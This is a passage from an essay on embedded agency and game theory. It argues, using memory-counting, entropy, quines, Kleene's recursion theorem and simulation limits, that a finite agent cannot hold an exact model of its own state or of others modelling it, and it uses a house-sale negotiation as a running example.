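# Why a finite agent cannot hold an exact model of itself modelling others, and how much of one it needs

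## The claim and the terms it needs

An embedded agent is an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It is made of the same stuff as everything around it and has limited memory and time. The most important thing for it to predict is often another agent, which may be predicting it in return. Such loops are familiar in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They also arise in agent foundations, a younger field about what rational agency could mean for an agent that cannot step outside its world. In both fields, the problem is that a finite agent seems to have no room for a complete model of anything that contains a complete model of the agent.

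A house sale in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is enough to raise the worry. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and she would like to pay $16,000. Suppose the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than keep it, and that each of them knows all this about the other. Both then prefer any price between those two figures to no sale, so the price depends on who gives way. The seller will give way if he expects the buyer to stand firm, so the buyer has to ask what he expects of her. But that depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Schelling found no end to this reasoning and turned to tactics that cut it short. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that she will forfeit $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost her over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to her. The seller can now predict that she will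 stand firm from her incentives alone, without working out what she expects of him.

Without such a bet, the buyer might try to model the seller completely, including everything in his memory. His memory includes his opinion of her, which he uses to decide, so her model of him includes a model of her. If his model of her is complete too, it includes everything in her memory, which contains her model of him. Her model would then have to contain itself, plus everything else about the seller.

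The regress requires either two agents who each hold a full model of the other, or one agent who tries to fully model a world that includes her. A seller who believes only that buyers always raise their offers by a tenth has a tiny model of the buyer, which she can copy in full without also having to copy a model of herself.

### Inside the world and outside it

The claim's usual form comes from the single-agent version. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that because an agent is part of its environment, it would have to model itself in every detail to model the environment in every detail. Its self-model, the part of its memory that represents the agent itself, would then have to be as big as the whole agent. They conclude, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This argument applies only to a fully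 detailed self-model, and nobody doubts that agents can model themselves roughly.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei, the outside agent, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy, the embedded agent, is inside the environment she is trying to influence, so she has to reason about herself too. She is smaller than the environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no clearly defined input and output channels.

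AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, is a precise counterpart to Alexei. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, so that shorter programs count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture. AIXI is not computable, although every environment it considers is. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and they list what an agent can do when it is larger than its environment: hold an exact model of it, work out the consequences of every possible course of action and, where it is uncertain, consider every way the environment could be. Most textbook accounts of rational choice assume some of this without saying so. Demski and Garrabrant write that an embedded agent can do none of it, "at least not in any straightforward way". This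 is a more careful statement than the line about the head.

More memory does not turn the embedded agent into Alexei. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. It uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of a world. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so in principle a pattern of cells could be an agent. However large that pattern grows, it covers only finitely many of the grid's cells.

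An agent smaller than the world might still contain a full description of it, because a description can be far shorter than the thing it describes. One short line, for example, can describe a memory that contains a million zeros. Demski and Garrabrant similarly write that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent has the right model of the world's laws and starting state, but not of everything that follows from them. Whether an agent can contain a model of itself therefore depends on what about the agent the model has to capture.

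### Code, state and choice

There are at least three candidates, and the definition of an agent in Lewandowski and colleagues separates them neatly. Their agent has a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a set of internal states and two fixed rules. Given an input *x* and an internal state *θ*, the update rule *u* yields the next internal state, and the output rule *π* yields what the agent does:

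θ′ = u(x; θ)  and  y = π(x; θ).

In the house sale, *x* is the seller's latest offer, *θ* is everything in the buyer's memory at that moment, and *y* is her reply. The agent's source code is the pair of rules, which stay the same throughout. Its state is its complete internal condition at one moment, here *θ*. Its future choices are the replies it has yet to give.

Code, state and choice can differ enormously in size. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, while a state of the grid may take millions of cells to write down. The buyer's reply to a final offer is yes or no, however much she is thinking about when she gives it. An argument about how much fits in memory therefore applies differently to each.

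The claim holds for the present state. A self-model that occupies only part of the agent's memory has fewer possible configurations than the whole memory, so at least two different states of the agent must get the same description, however the model is stored.

The claim is not true in general for source code. A program can contain or rebuild its own complete text, using a technique called quining. Demski and Garrabrant rely on it in an example where an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent and its universe are two short programs that refer to each other's code, and neither has to be bigger than the other for this to work.

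Future choices are harder to deal with. The buyer's code, state and input together determine the next reply, so a reasoner who has all three has, in a sense, everything she needs to predict it. To predict later replies, she would also need the offers that the seller has not yet made. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner who gives probability 1 to every logical truth, should know her own action once she knows her own source code. This knowledge can prevent her from evaluating the acts she won't take. To evaluate an act A, she asks how probable a good result B is given A, which is P(B and A) divided by P(A). If she is already certain that she will not do A, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

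Real agents are not ideal Bayesians, and they may know the rule without knowing its output. An agent could run its own decision procedure to find out, but then it has already made the decision. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the same discussion, describes how two agents enter an infinite loop if each runs the other's computation to see what the other does.

A prediction can also fail because the agent it describes learns of it and acts against it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, while the construction crew sees the map and builds the road to prove it wrong. Even a mapmaker with unlimited memory could not draw a correct map, because the crew would respond to whatever was drawn. When nobody is trying to defeat the prediction, an agent may know very well what it or someone else will do.

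The difference between state and choice also explains how two results that sound contradictory can both be true. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe the same regress as in the house sale. They criticise standard "decoupled" agents, which treat their own decision rule as separate from the world, and propose an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. They show that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of each other without the reasoning having to stop at some last level. These agents predict each other's behaviour, which need not involve copying each other's memory. They also start from a probability distribution over every computable universe, which no finite machine could compute. Still, the result shows that mutual prediction is coherent, so it would be wrong to read the line about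 the head as ruling it out.

### Lossy models, two coins and nesting

If an embedded agent cannot hold a complete model of the state, its model has to leave something out, and it helps to have terms for what it omits. Two coins on a table can illustrate most of these terms.

A lossless model lets a reader recover the modelled system's state exactly. "Left coin heads, right coin tails" is a lossless model of how two coins lie. A lossy model gives the same description to several different states. "One head" is lossy because it fits both heads-tails and tails-heads. A lossy model can still be correct, and for some purposes it is as useful as a lossless one. "One head" is enough to settle a bet on the number of heads, but it doesn't help settle a bet on the left coin.

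The other terms describe what an agent believes before it looks. The joint distribution of several variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. If two fair coins are tossed separately, each of the four combinations of heads and tails has probability 1/4. If the coins are first glued side by side with the same face up, heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 1/2, and mixed results never occur. The marginal distribution gives the probabilities of one variable taken alone. Each coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads, glued or not, so an agent that keeps only the marginals cannot tell a glued pair from a loose one. In the house sale, "she gives way half the time" and "he gives way half the time" are marginals. They don't determine whether the two ever stand firm together, which is when the sale falls through.

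Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. Two loose coins have an entropy of 2 bits and the glued pair has 1, because a single yes-or-no answer then reveals everything. Entropy matters for memory because it bounds lossless storage. Over a long run of tosses, no record that lets a reader recover every result can use fewer bits per toss, on average, than the entropy. A memory of *n* two-way switches has 2ⁿ possible states, and its entropy is at most *n* bits, which it reaches when all those states are equally likely.

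Nesting depth is the number of nested "thinks" in a model. If the seller's model of the buyer is "she will pay $18,000", the depth is zero. "She thinks I will take $17,000" has depth one, and "she thinks that I think she will pay $18,000" has depth two.

The economist John Harsanyi gave this ladder its standard mathematical form. In Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, a player's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over what the other player might want. The second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order expectations that the other might hold, and the *k*-th is a distribution over the other's expectations of order *k* − 1. Harsanyi's order is thus the nesting depth plus one. With *n* players, each needs *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones, so in a five-player game each needs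 4 and then 16. Harsanyi blamed the regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information, and he spelled it out mainly to replace it with a single probability distribution that all the players know. The analyst then no longer has to write out the ladder, but this does not obviously reduce the depth of reasoning attributed to the players. Kets (2014) observes in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* that the usual framework still models them as if that depth were infinite.

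With these terms, we can split the claim into three questions. First, which lossless models can a finite memory not hold, and under what assumptions? Second, what can an embedded agent have instead, given that it can know its own code and that at least some idealised agents predict each other without contradiction? Third, how much of a model does a decision need? The buyer only has to say yes or no to $18,000. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled two boxes according to what it expects the agent to choose. The agent again has only two options, and it is far from clear that the agent needs to know much about the predictor beyond its accuracy.

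## Why a finite memory cannot hold its own complete state

Picture an agent's memory as a row of two-way switches. The self-model takes up *m* of them. The other *r* switches hold everything else, such as what the agent has seen, what it wants, the sum it is halfway through and its opinion of other agents. The agent's state is the setting of the whole row at one moment. The argument that no self-model can capture this state exactly rests on five premises:

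1. The memory is finite. It has *m* + *r* switches and no more.
2. The self-model is only a part of the memory, so *r* is greater than zero.
3. Every combination of switch settings can occur.
4. Anyone reading the model follows a fixed rule and looks only at the model's own *m* switches.
5. The model is exact. Whatever state the row is in, the rule recovers that state from the model as it stands at the same moment.

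The row has 2ᵐ⁺ʳ possible states. The model's switches have 2ᵐ settings, and the rule turns each setting into one description, so there are at most 2ᵐ descriptions. If the model is exact, every state needs its own description, so 2ᵐ must be at least 2ᵐ⁺ʳ. That holds only when *r* is zero, but *r* is greater than zero, so the model cannot be exact.

Suppose the model has eight switches and everything else has four. Then 256 descriptions have to cover 4,096 states, or 16 states each on average. Telling 16 states apart takes four bits, so the model is four bits short of a complete description. A larger model would not help, because with 800 switches in the model and four outside it, each description would still cover 16 states on average. A cleverer code would not help either, because the count doesn't depend on what the settings stand for.

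The loss is always *r* bits, the size of the part of the memory outside the model. That part doesn't fit, but the model's description of itself needs no extra bits, because the reading rule can take the model's settings straight from the model. A wall map could do much the same with a note, at the spot where it hangs, that reads "for this wall, see this map". This self-reference stops the regress, even though the house sale made the trouble look like a model that has to contain itself.

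Another proof needs no counting. Two states can agree on all eight of the model's switches and differ in one of the other four. Someone who reads only the model will get the same description of both states, and that description will be wrong for at least one of them.

The model can still be right by luck. Each of its 256 settings is shared by 16 states, and the description can match only one of them, so it can be exactly right in 256 of the 4,096 states. If all the states are equally likely, guessing the other four switches at random would do just as well.

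### What the model leaves unknown

The count gives a state that the agent is in all day the same weight as one that it enters once a year. Entropy takes the difference into account. Write *M* for the setting of the model and *R* for the setting of the rest. The conditional entropy H(R|M) is the uncertainty about *R* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *M*. The entropy of the whole memory is the sum of two parts,

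H(M, R) = H(M) + H(R|M),

and *m* switches can hold at most *m* bits, so

H(R|M) ≥ H(M, R) − m.

If all 4,096 states are equally likely, the whole memory has an entropy of 12 bits, and the model leaves at least 12 − 8 = 4 of those bits unknown, as before.

H(R|M) can be much lower when some patterns are more likely than others. Suppose the four outside switches are in one usual pattern 99% of the time, whatever the model's setting, and otherwise take any of the other 15 patterns with equal probability. H(R|M) is then about 0.12 bits instead of 4, and a self-model that always describes the usual pattern is right 99% of the time. The argument rules out a self-model that is right in every possible state, but an agent with regular habits may do very well with one that is right in nearly all the states that actually occur.

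H(R|M) is zero if and only if *M* determines *R*, which can happen even in a finite memory. Suppose four of the model's eight switches always copy the four outside it. Only 256 of the 4,096 states can then occur, and the model is enough to recover each of them exactly. The premise that every combination of settings can occur is false for this agent. The copying reduces the memory's capacity, because its twelve switches never hold more than eight bits.

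Between these extremes there is a trade-off. The mutual information I(M;R) is the number of bits that knowing *M* tells about *R*, and

H(M, R) = H(M) + H(R) − I(M;R) ≤ m + r − I(M;R).

Every bit that the model carries about the rest is therefore one bit less that the memory as a whole can hold. Here are three versions of the twelve-switch agent, with all the states that can occur equally likely:

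| Outside switches that the model copies | States that can occur | Bits the model leaves unknown | Bits the whole memory holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 256 | 0 | 8 |

The agent that copies nothing hardly has a self-model, since its eight "model" switches carry no information about the other four. Any real self-model takes up some capacity, and which bits are worth copying depends on the decisions the agent has to make. The argument rules out an exact self-model only when the agent uses the rest of its memory for something the model doesn't determine.

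### Other people in the self-model

The switches outside the self-model include the agent's model of everyone else. Suppose the buyer in the house sale learns more about the seller and uses ten more switches to model him. Her self-model still has eight switches, but the rest of her memory has grown from four to fourteen. The self-model now captures a smaller share of her complete state, and each of its 256 possible descriptions has to cover 16,384 states on average.

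She doesn't have to copy her opinion of the seller, *O*, into her self-model, *M*, because she can read it where it is stored. If she does, *M* and *O* together act as her self-model, and her remaining uncertainty about the rest of her memory, *W*, is H(W|M, O). She can therefore know exactly what she thinks of the seller, including what she thinks he thinks of her. But she cannot also know everything else in her memory at the same time unless *M* and *O* determine all of *W*.

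Now let the seller model her in return. Her memory has *m₁* switches for her model of him and *r₁* for everything else, and his has *m₂* and *r₂*. If both models are exact, and every setting of either memory can occur, then

m₁ ≥ m₂ + r₂  and  m₂ ≥ m₁ + r₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives m₁ + m₂ ≥ m₁ + m₂ + r₁ + r₂, so r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0. Each person's memory would hold only a record of the other's, with no switches left for the house or its price.

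A large enough agent can hold an exact model of a smaller one. A buyer with 20 switches, 12 for the seller and 8 for everything else, can exactly model a seller with 12 switches in total. If the seller uses 8 of his switches to model the buyer, and all her states are equally likely, his model will lack at least 12 of the 20 bits needed to specify her state.

The memory shortfall grows with the number of agents. If three agents each model both of the others exactly, each model must be at least as big as the other two agents' memories combined. Together, the three models must then be at least twice as big as the three memories that contain them, which is impossible unless every memory is empty. For the same reason, a perfect brain scanner would not let someone learn everything a thousand other people know. If their brains were as full as hers and had little in common, she could take in about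 a thousandth of the total, and she would have to erase everything she already knew to do it.

The entropy version of the two-agent proof doesn't need the assumption that every setting can occur. If both models are exact, her model determines his state and his model determines hers. A variable cannot have more entropy than something that determines it, and a whole memory determines the model inside it. Therefore

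H(her state) ≤ H(his model) ≤ H(his state) ≤ H(her model) ≤ H(her state).

The chain begins and ends with the same entropy, so all the entropies in it are equal. Her state has no more entropy than her model of him, so that model determines everything else in her memory. In the same way, his model of her determines everything else in his.

This conclusion is weaker than the one from counting switches, but it is harder to avoid. Both agents can now have switches outside their models, and those switches can hold facts about the house, as long as the other agent's memory reflects the same facts. But neither agent can hold anything private. If the buyer starts to wonder whether to walk out, the seller's model of her has to change at the same instant, which is a strange requirement for two people haggling.

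A similar calculation covers inexact models. The bits her model leaves unknown about him, plus the bits his model leaves unknown about her, total at least the number of bits in the two memories that their owners' models of each other do not determine. If each agent uses eight switches for its model and four for everything else, and all states are equally likely, the two models together leave at least eight bits unknown. The agents can change how the unknown bits are divided between them by changing the sizes of their models, but they can't eliminate them without giving up the independent use of their other switches.

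### Breuer's theorem

The proof that compares two states that share a model has a counterpart in measurement theory. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or partly by chance.

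It treats a measurement as a map from each state of the measured system to the resulting state of the observer. When the observer is inside the system, the observer's state is the state of the whole minus everything outside the observer. The proof assumes proper inclusion, which means that at least two states of the whole agree on the observer and differ elsewhere. Since the observer is in the same state in both cases, nothing in the observer can distinguish them. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in roughly this form and adds that every nontrivial combination of an observer and an outside system has such a pair of states. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* attributes this to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole.

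Proper inclusion plays the same role here as the free outside switches did in the counting argument, but it can be stated without referring to switches or a finite memory. Both assumptions fail for the twelve-switch agent whose model copies all four outside switches. No two of that agent's possible states agree on the model and differ elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Breuer also shows, as a corollary, that an observer cannot measure Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) correlations between themselves and an outside system. These correlations link the results of measurements on two quantum systems. The glued coins from the previous section give a rough classical picture. An observer who was one of the two coins would have only its own marginal distribution, which contains no evidence of the glue.

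For quantum systems, the theorem does not specify how to describe the observer's own part of the whole. According to *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, Breuer had to assume a formula that averages over everything outside the observer. The claims about quantum measurement depend on this assumption, although the impossibility of telling all the states apart does not.

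*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a different kind of proof for a related result. It defines an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state indicating either "yes" or "no". An observer tests a property perfectly only if the answer is correct for every state the observed system might be in. Without this requirement, an observer stuck on "yes" could count as perfect in about half of all cases without observing anything. Aerts also requires that an observer who can test a yes-or-no property can switch to a state that gives the opposite answers.

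A table can represent an observer observing itself. It has a row for every state the observer might be in, a column for every state from which it might observe, and a "yes" or "no" in each cell. On the diagonal, the two states are the same. Flipping every answer on the diagonal produces a list that differs from each column in at least one place, so no column can perfectly test for the property whose correct answers are on that list. Aerts uses a diagonal argument of this type to conclude that observers have yes-or-no properties that they cannot observe perfectly in themselves. Since Aerts defines a state by the properties that hold in it, no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

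The construction crew that builds its road to prove the map wrong makes the same kind of flip. Extra memory cannot prevent it, so in that respect the result is stronger than the counting argument. But the result guarantees only that some property will be missed, and the property in the table is contrived, so it gives the buyer no reason to doubt that she knows how much she is willing to pay.

### A map of England in England

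In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's survey, a reader disputes that an agent cannot represent the whole world just because it is smaller than the world. Many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, and the reader asks why an agent couldn't similarly contain an exact representation of a world bigger than itself.

In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing on it a perfect map of England that shows every marking on the country's surface. The map is one of those markings, so it has to show itself. That smaller picture must contain a still smaller one, and so on without end. If an observer with perfect eyesight found a map with no map inside it, she would know that the mapmaker had failed. Royce is best known to readers of Jorge Luis Borges for this map (Peters, 2008, *Resemblance made absolutely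 exact*).

Royce admitted that people could not build the map, and that it would require space to be infinitely divisible. If England is about 600 kilometres long and each map is drawn inside the last at a scale of 1 to 1,000, the first map is 600 metres long, the second is 60 centimetres, and the third is 0.6 millimetres. The fifth is only a few atoms across, and the sixth would have to be smaller than an atom.

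Royce connects the map with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity. A collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of a proper part of it, and finite if they cannot. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense, since each can be paired with its double, and so is a fractal that contains an exact copy of itself. The objection therefore relies on a property that a finite memory lacks by Dedekind's definition. Another reader made the same point in reply to the comment, noting that "smaller" can mean being a part of something or having fewer elements, and that these meanings differ only for infinite sets. A finite agent in an infinite world still has a finite memory, so the limit still applies, as the Game of Life example showed.

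Unlike a finite agent, an infinite agent can hold an exact model of itself without giving up any capacity. Its model would still miss any variation in the rest of the memory that left the model unchanged, but some of the model's switches can copy the rest. If the model's switches are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the even ones can copy everything outside the model. That leaves infinitely many odd ones, so the model has as much room for other things as it had before.

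Dedekind argued that the realm of his own thoughts was infinite. For any thought *s*, there is a further thought that *s* can be an object of his thinking. Different thoughts give different further thoughts, and some things he can think about, such as his own self, are not further thoughts of this kind. The realm therefore pairs off one-to-one with a proper part of itself, which makes it infinite. This resembles the nesting in "she thinks that I think", and the argument may well hold for everything he *could* think. At any one moment, however, a finite memory holds only finitely many thoughts, so it must hold some without their further thoughts. Royce believed that the self in its complete expression does represent itself in this way, but "of course not in our own psychological life from instant to instant".

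### Compressed, identical and out-of-date copies

Real memories contain a lot of repetition, so a compressed description may fit where a plain one would not. If the four outside switches are always either all on or all off, the twelve-switch memory has only 512 possible states, and the model has to lose one bit instead of four. But the entropy argument already covers compression, because no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. An exact self-model is possible only if the entropy of the entire memory is at most *m* bits.

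An agent short of memory is also unlikely to have much of such slack. If it could compress its state, it could use the freed switches to store more, and once those were full, little would be left to compress. The same applies to the agents it is trying to model, so compression makes them easier to model only if they haven't already used it to store more themselves.

Compression probably works better across several minds than within one, since people have much in common. The buyer might keep one general description of people, based partly on herself, plus a list of the ways the seller differs. This saves a lot of memory if the model is rough, but an exact model's list has to cover every passing thought he has, and must also fit in her memory. Even if she used her entire memory to model him, and he did the same with her, the contents of each memory would have to determine the contents of the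 other, so neither could hold anything the other lacked.

The counting argument allows an agent to hold an exact model of its state simply by being in that state, since everything is a perfect copy of itself. This is the case where *r* is zero and the whole memory is the model. But such a model is of little use to the agent. A brain is in some exact state at every moment, yet its owner can't report what each neuron is doing. A separate model of herself would let the buyer try out an offer of $18,500 and see what it leads to without changing her own state, which she can't do if she is her only model.

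An agent with enough unused memory can instead store a snapshot of an earlier moment. Suppose the agent is using only four of its twelve switches and the other eight are off. It copies the four into four of the unused ones. The copy, together with the fact that the other eight were off, exactly describes the agent's whole state just before the copying. The proofs don't rule this out because they concern models of the present state, and Breuer's theorem is also explicitly about present states.

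This works because the agent had unused switches. By the time it finishes, its state has changed, if only because the state now includes the snapshot. A second complete snapshot takes four more switches, provided the first stays in place and counts as a record of itself. That fills the memory, so to take a third, the agent has to overwrite one of the earlier snapshots, which was part of the state it wanted to record.

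If nothing has come in from outside since an old snapshot of the agent was taken, that snapshot and the agent's source code, which a program can hold in full, together determine its present state. The present state then adds no information to them, so working it out this way doesn't conflict with the entropy argument. But the agent would have to simulate itself from the snapshot onwards, including the part where it starts simulating. Unless it finds a shortcut, each simulated step takes at least one real step, and the real state has moved on by then. Working backwards from the present to an earlier state is no easier, because an agent that forgets anything has at least two possible pasts that lead to the same present.

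In a negotiation, information does come in from outside. If the seller names one of eight equally likely prices, then once the buyer hears it, her snapshot from before the offer leaves three bits of her present state unknown.

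## What an agent can know of its own code and choices

The counting argument works because the switches outside the self-model can change while the model stays the same. But an agent's source code is the same rule in all 4,096 states of the twelve-switch memory, so a description of it that is right in one state is right in all of them. Because the code never varies, its entropy is zero bits.

The text of the code still takes up room. If a program holds its own complete text, that text has to include the part of the program that holds the text, so it seems the program would have to be longer than itself.

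### Building a quine

Programmers get round this with a quine, a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. A quine can't just be `print('...')` with the whole program between the quotation marks, because the command, brackets and quotation marks take up nine characters. The program is therefore always at least nine characters longer than what it prints.

What works is to store a template of the program with a gap in it, and then fill the gap with the template. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

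```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the template under the name `s`. Inside the template, `%r` marks the gap, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign when the gap is filled. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output is `s = ` followed by the quoted template, then a second line that reads `print(s % s)`, so it matches the program character for character.

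The template has a gap where a copy of itself would go. The program uses the template twice, once as the outline of the text and once to fill the gap, so there is no regress.

A program can do other things with its text besides print it. This one stores the text under the name `me` and counts its characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The program prints 67, its own length. A much longer program could replace the last line, with the same change made in the template, and it could examine its own full text. Every instruction would then appear twice, roughly doubling the length of the text. In a language that can run stored text as code, one copy and a few extra characters are enough.

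The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. Take any computable procedure *f* that has two inputs, the text of a program and some other input *x*. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program *e* which, for every *x*, does exactly what *f* does when it gets *e*'s own text along with *x*:

e(x) = f(e, x).

If *f* never finishes on those inputs, neither does *e*.

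The proof follows the same plan as the quine. Let fix(q, y) be the text of the program that runs *q* with its first input set to *y*. A program can produce this text by simple editing. Let *g* be a program that takes inputs *q* and *x*, computes fix(q, q), and gives it to *f* along with *x*. Let *e* be fix(g, g). Running *e* on *x* means running *g* on *g* and *x*, which gives f(fix(g, g), x) = f(e, x). The text of *g* serves as both instructions and data, as the template did.

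Since *f* can be any computable procedure, an agent can do anything with its own code that it could do with someone else's. It can search the code for mistakes, simulate it on an imagined offer, or look for proofs about what it will do. A version of the theorem for pairs of programs also lets each program obtain the other's text. If the buyer and seller in the house sale were programs, each could obtain the full text of both.

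### A loop instead of an endless tower

A model can refer back to itself in much the same way. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives an example that uses a causal diagram, a chart of variables with arrows from causes to effects, to calculate 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The model has a number *n*, which starts at 4, and a result, which is *n* times the result of a copy of the whole model with *n* lowered by one. When *n* is 0, the result is 1. A full drawing of this diagram would never end, because even the copy with *n* = 0 contains a copy with *n* = −1. The written version has four short definitions, one of which mentions the model by name. Calculating the answer, 24, requires opening only the copies for *n* = 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

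The buyer could store her endless series of beliefs about the seller in two entries: "the seller gives the reply that suits him best, given his model of the buyer" and "the buyer gives the reply that suits her best, given her model of the seller". Each entry points to the other, so she can follow "she thinks that he thinks that she thinks" to any depth without using more memory.

In a discussion below adamShimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth says that his model of the world has to include a copy of itself, because he is part of the world. He would write the model as the causal-diagram version of a quine. He is too small to expand the whole thing, so he would expand only the parts he needs. The question that interests him is which queries such a model can answer, and how fast. adamShimi asks why the copy is necessary, since Wentworth could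 treat himself as a black box. Wentworth replies that he would still need to know which outputs the box gives for which inputs. He would also want to learn from a brain scan, which he couldn't do if his model left out the inside of the box.

A loop saves memory only if the levels of the tower repeat. If the seller's picture of the buyer differs from the buyer's picture of herself, and his picture of her picture of him is different again, each difference needs its own storage. The loop also doesn't guarantee an answer. The multiplication stops because it counts down to 0, but nothing in the buyer's two entries counts down, so she has to stop at some level or find a pair of replies that are consistent with each other.

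### Is a part smaller than the whole?

In the same post, adamShimi repeats the regress argument and concludes that an agent's model of its world cannot be exact. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov, who also writes about agent foundations, objected that this sounded like a proof that quines don't exist. adamShimi agreed that he had mixed up two kinds of self-reference and reworded the argument to say that the model has to be inexact because the agent is "inside the world and thus smaller". Nesov replied that this repeated the error, and asked what "smaller" was supposed to mean.

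His counterexample uses two programs, A and A′, that behave the same way but have different texts. The agent correctly thinks of itself as A. The world is a program W(A′), which contains A′ but not A. W(A′) can't be part of A′, because it contains A′, but it can be part of A.

In the house sale, A′ might be the one-line program "offer $16,000", and W(A′) a complete program for the sale with A′ as the buyer. A is a much longer program that contains the whole text of W(A′), uses it to work out what various offers would lead to, and then offers $16,000. The sale goes the same way with A as with A′, so W(A′) predicts it correctly, even though W(A′) is shorter than A, which is part of the sale. A doesn't have to know from the start that it behaves like A′, but working this out would help, because A could then see the consequences of its own acts in the model.

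The example works because one behaviour can have many descriptions, some far longer than others. Any program that acts the same as an agent is an exact description of its behaviour, so such a description has no fixed size to compare with the size of the world. The counting argument could use a part of a finite memory because that part has a fixed size.

adamShimi's last defence was to quote Demski and Garrabrant's line about the agent's own head, and to say that he was only summarising their view. Nesov called the line sloppy, but allowed that it made some sense in context because of the qualifier "in every detail". adamShimi then asked him for a better sentence, and the thread ends there.

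Nesov is right about descriptions of behaviour, and I do not think the counting argument loses anything by it.

The machine that runs A has all of W(A′) in its memory, while the buyer in W(A′) has only a single line in hers. The model is exact about the buyer's actions but wrong about her memory.

Quines have the same limitation. They reproduce code but not the contents of registers and memory. Suppose a neural network misclassifies a picture. Its code fixes how the artificial neurons behave and learn, but the mistake probably comes from the connection strengths it has learned, which are part of its state. If the network has stopped learning, those strengths no longer change and can count as code. A quine could then include them, though its text would be much longer. A quine can include anything that stays fixed, which rules out the agent's current thoughts.

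### Running the code and reasoning about it

An agent that has its own code may still not know what the code will do. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the example of someone who hears the product of two huge primes. The product determines the primes, but it would be absurd to say that the listener therefore knows them.

The direct way to find out what code will do is to run it, but an agent doesn't have time to simulate its entire decision while making it. Suppose an agent takes *T* steps to decide and runs the full simulation during those steps. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, and the agent needs at least one more to act on the result. The decision therefore takes at least *T* + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption. A faster computer doesn't help, because the simulation and the decision both run on it.

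Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at MIRI, described a related problem in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent that learns by comparing hypotheses has to do some work on each of them, so it needs more computation than any one hypothesis. If it runs 100 hypotheses for 1,000 steps each, it takes at least 100,000 steps, and no hypothesis can simulate all of those in 1,000. She concludes that the agent needs too much computation to be in its own hypothesis space. But a hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the agent step by step. A quick program that behaves the same way, like A′, might still be among the hypotheses.

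Two agents that simulate each other to the end are in a worse position. If the first takes *T₁* steps and the second *T₂*, then

T₁ ≥ T₂ + 1  and  T₂ ≥ T₁ + 1.

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so no finite numbers of steps can satisfy them. Neither agent ever finishes, because each simulation starts another one inside it.

All of this assumes that the agent goes through every step, but it can often predict the result without doing so. Suppose a program counts to 10³⁰ and then refuses the offer. At a billion steps per second, it would run for about 30 trillion years, but anyone who reads the last line can predict the refusal at once. If the last line of the buyer's program lowers any offer above $18,000 to $18,000, a one-line proof shows that she will never offer more, whatever the rest of the program does. Even the two agents that simulate each other are easy to reason about, because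 the two inequalities prove that they never finish, which no one could learn by running them.

Proving what a program does can succeed where running it fails, because a proof may cover many steps at once or ignore steps that don't affect the result. Alan Turing proved that no single program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it ever finishes. Proofs about particular programs are still possible and common, and some programs can even cooperate based on proofs about each other.

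### An agent that defies its prediction

Diagonalisation is an obstacle that neither speed nor clever proofs can remove. Here is a buyer who asks a predictor what she will do, and then does the opposite:

```
def buyer():
    p = predict(buyer)
    if p == 'accept':
        return 'refuse'
    return 'accept'
```

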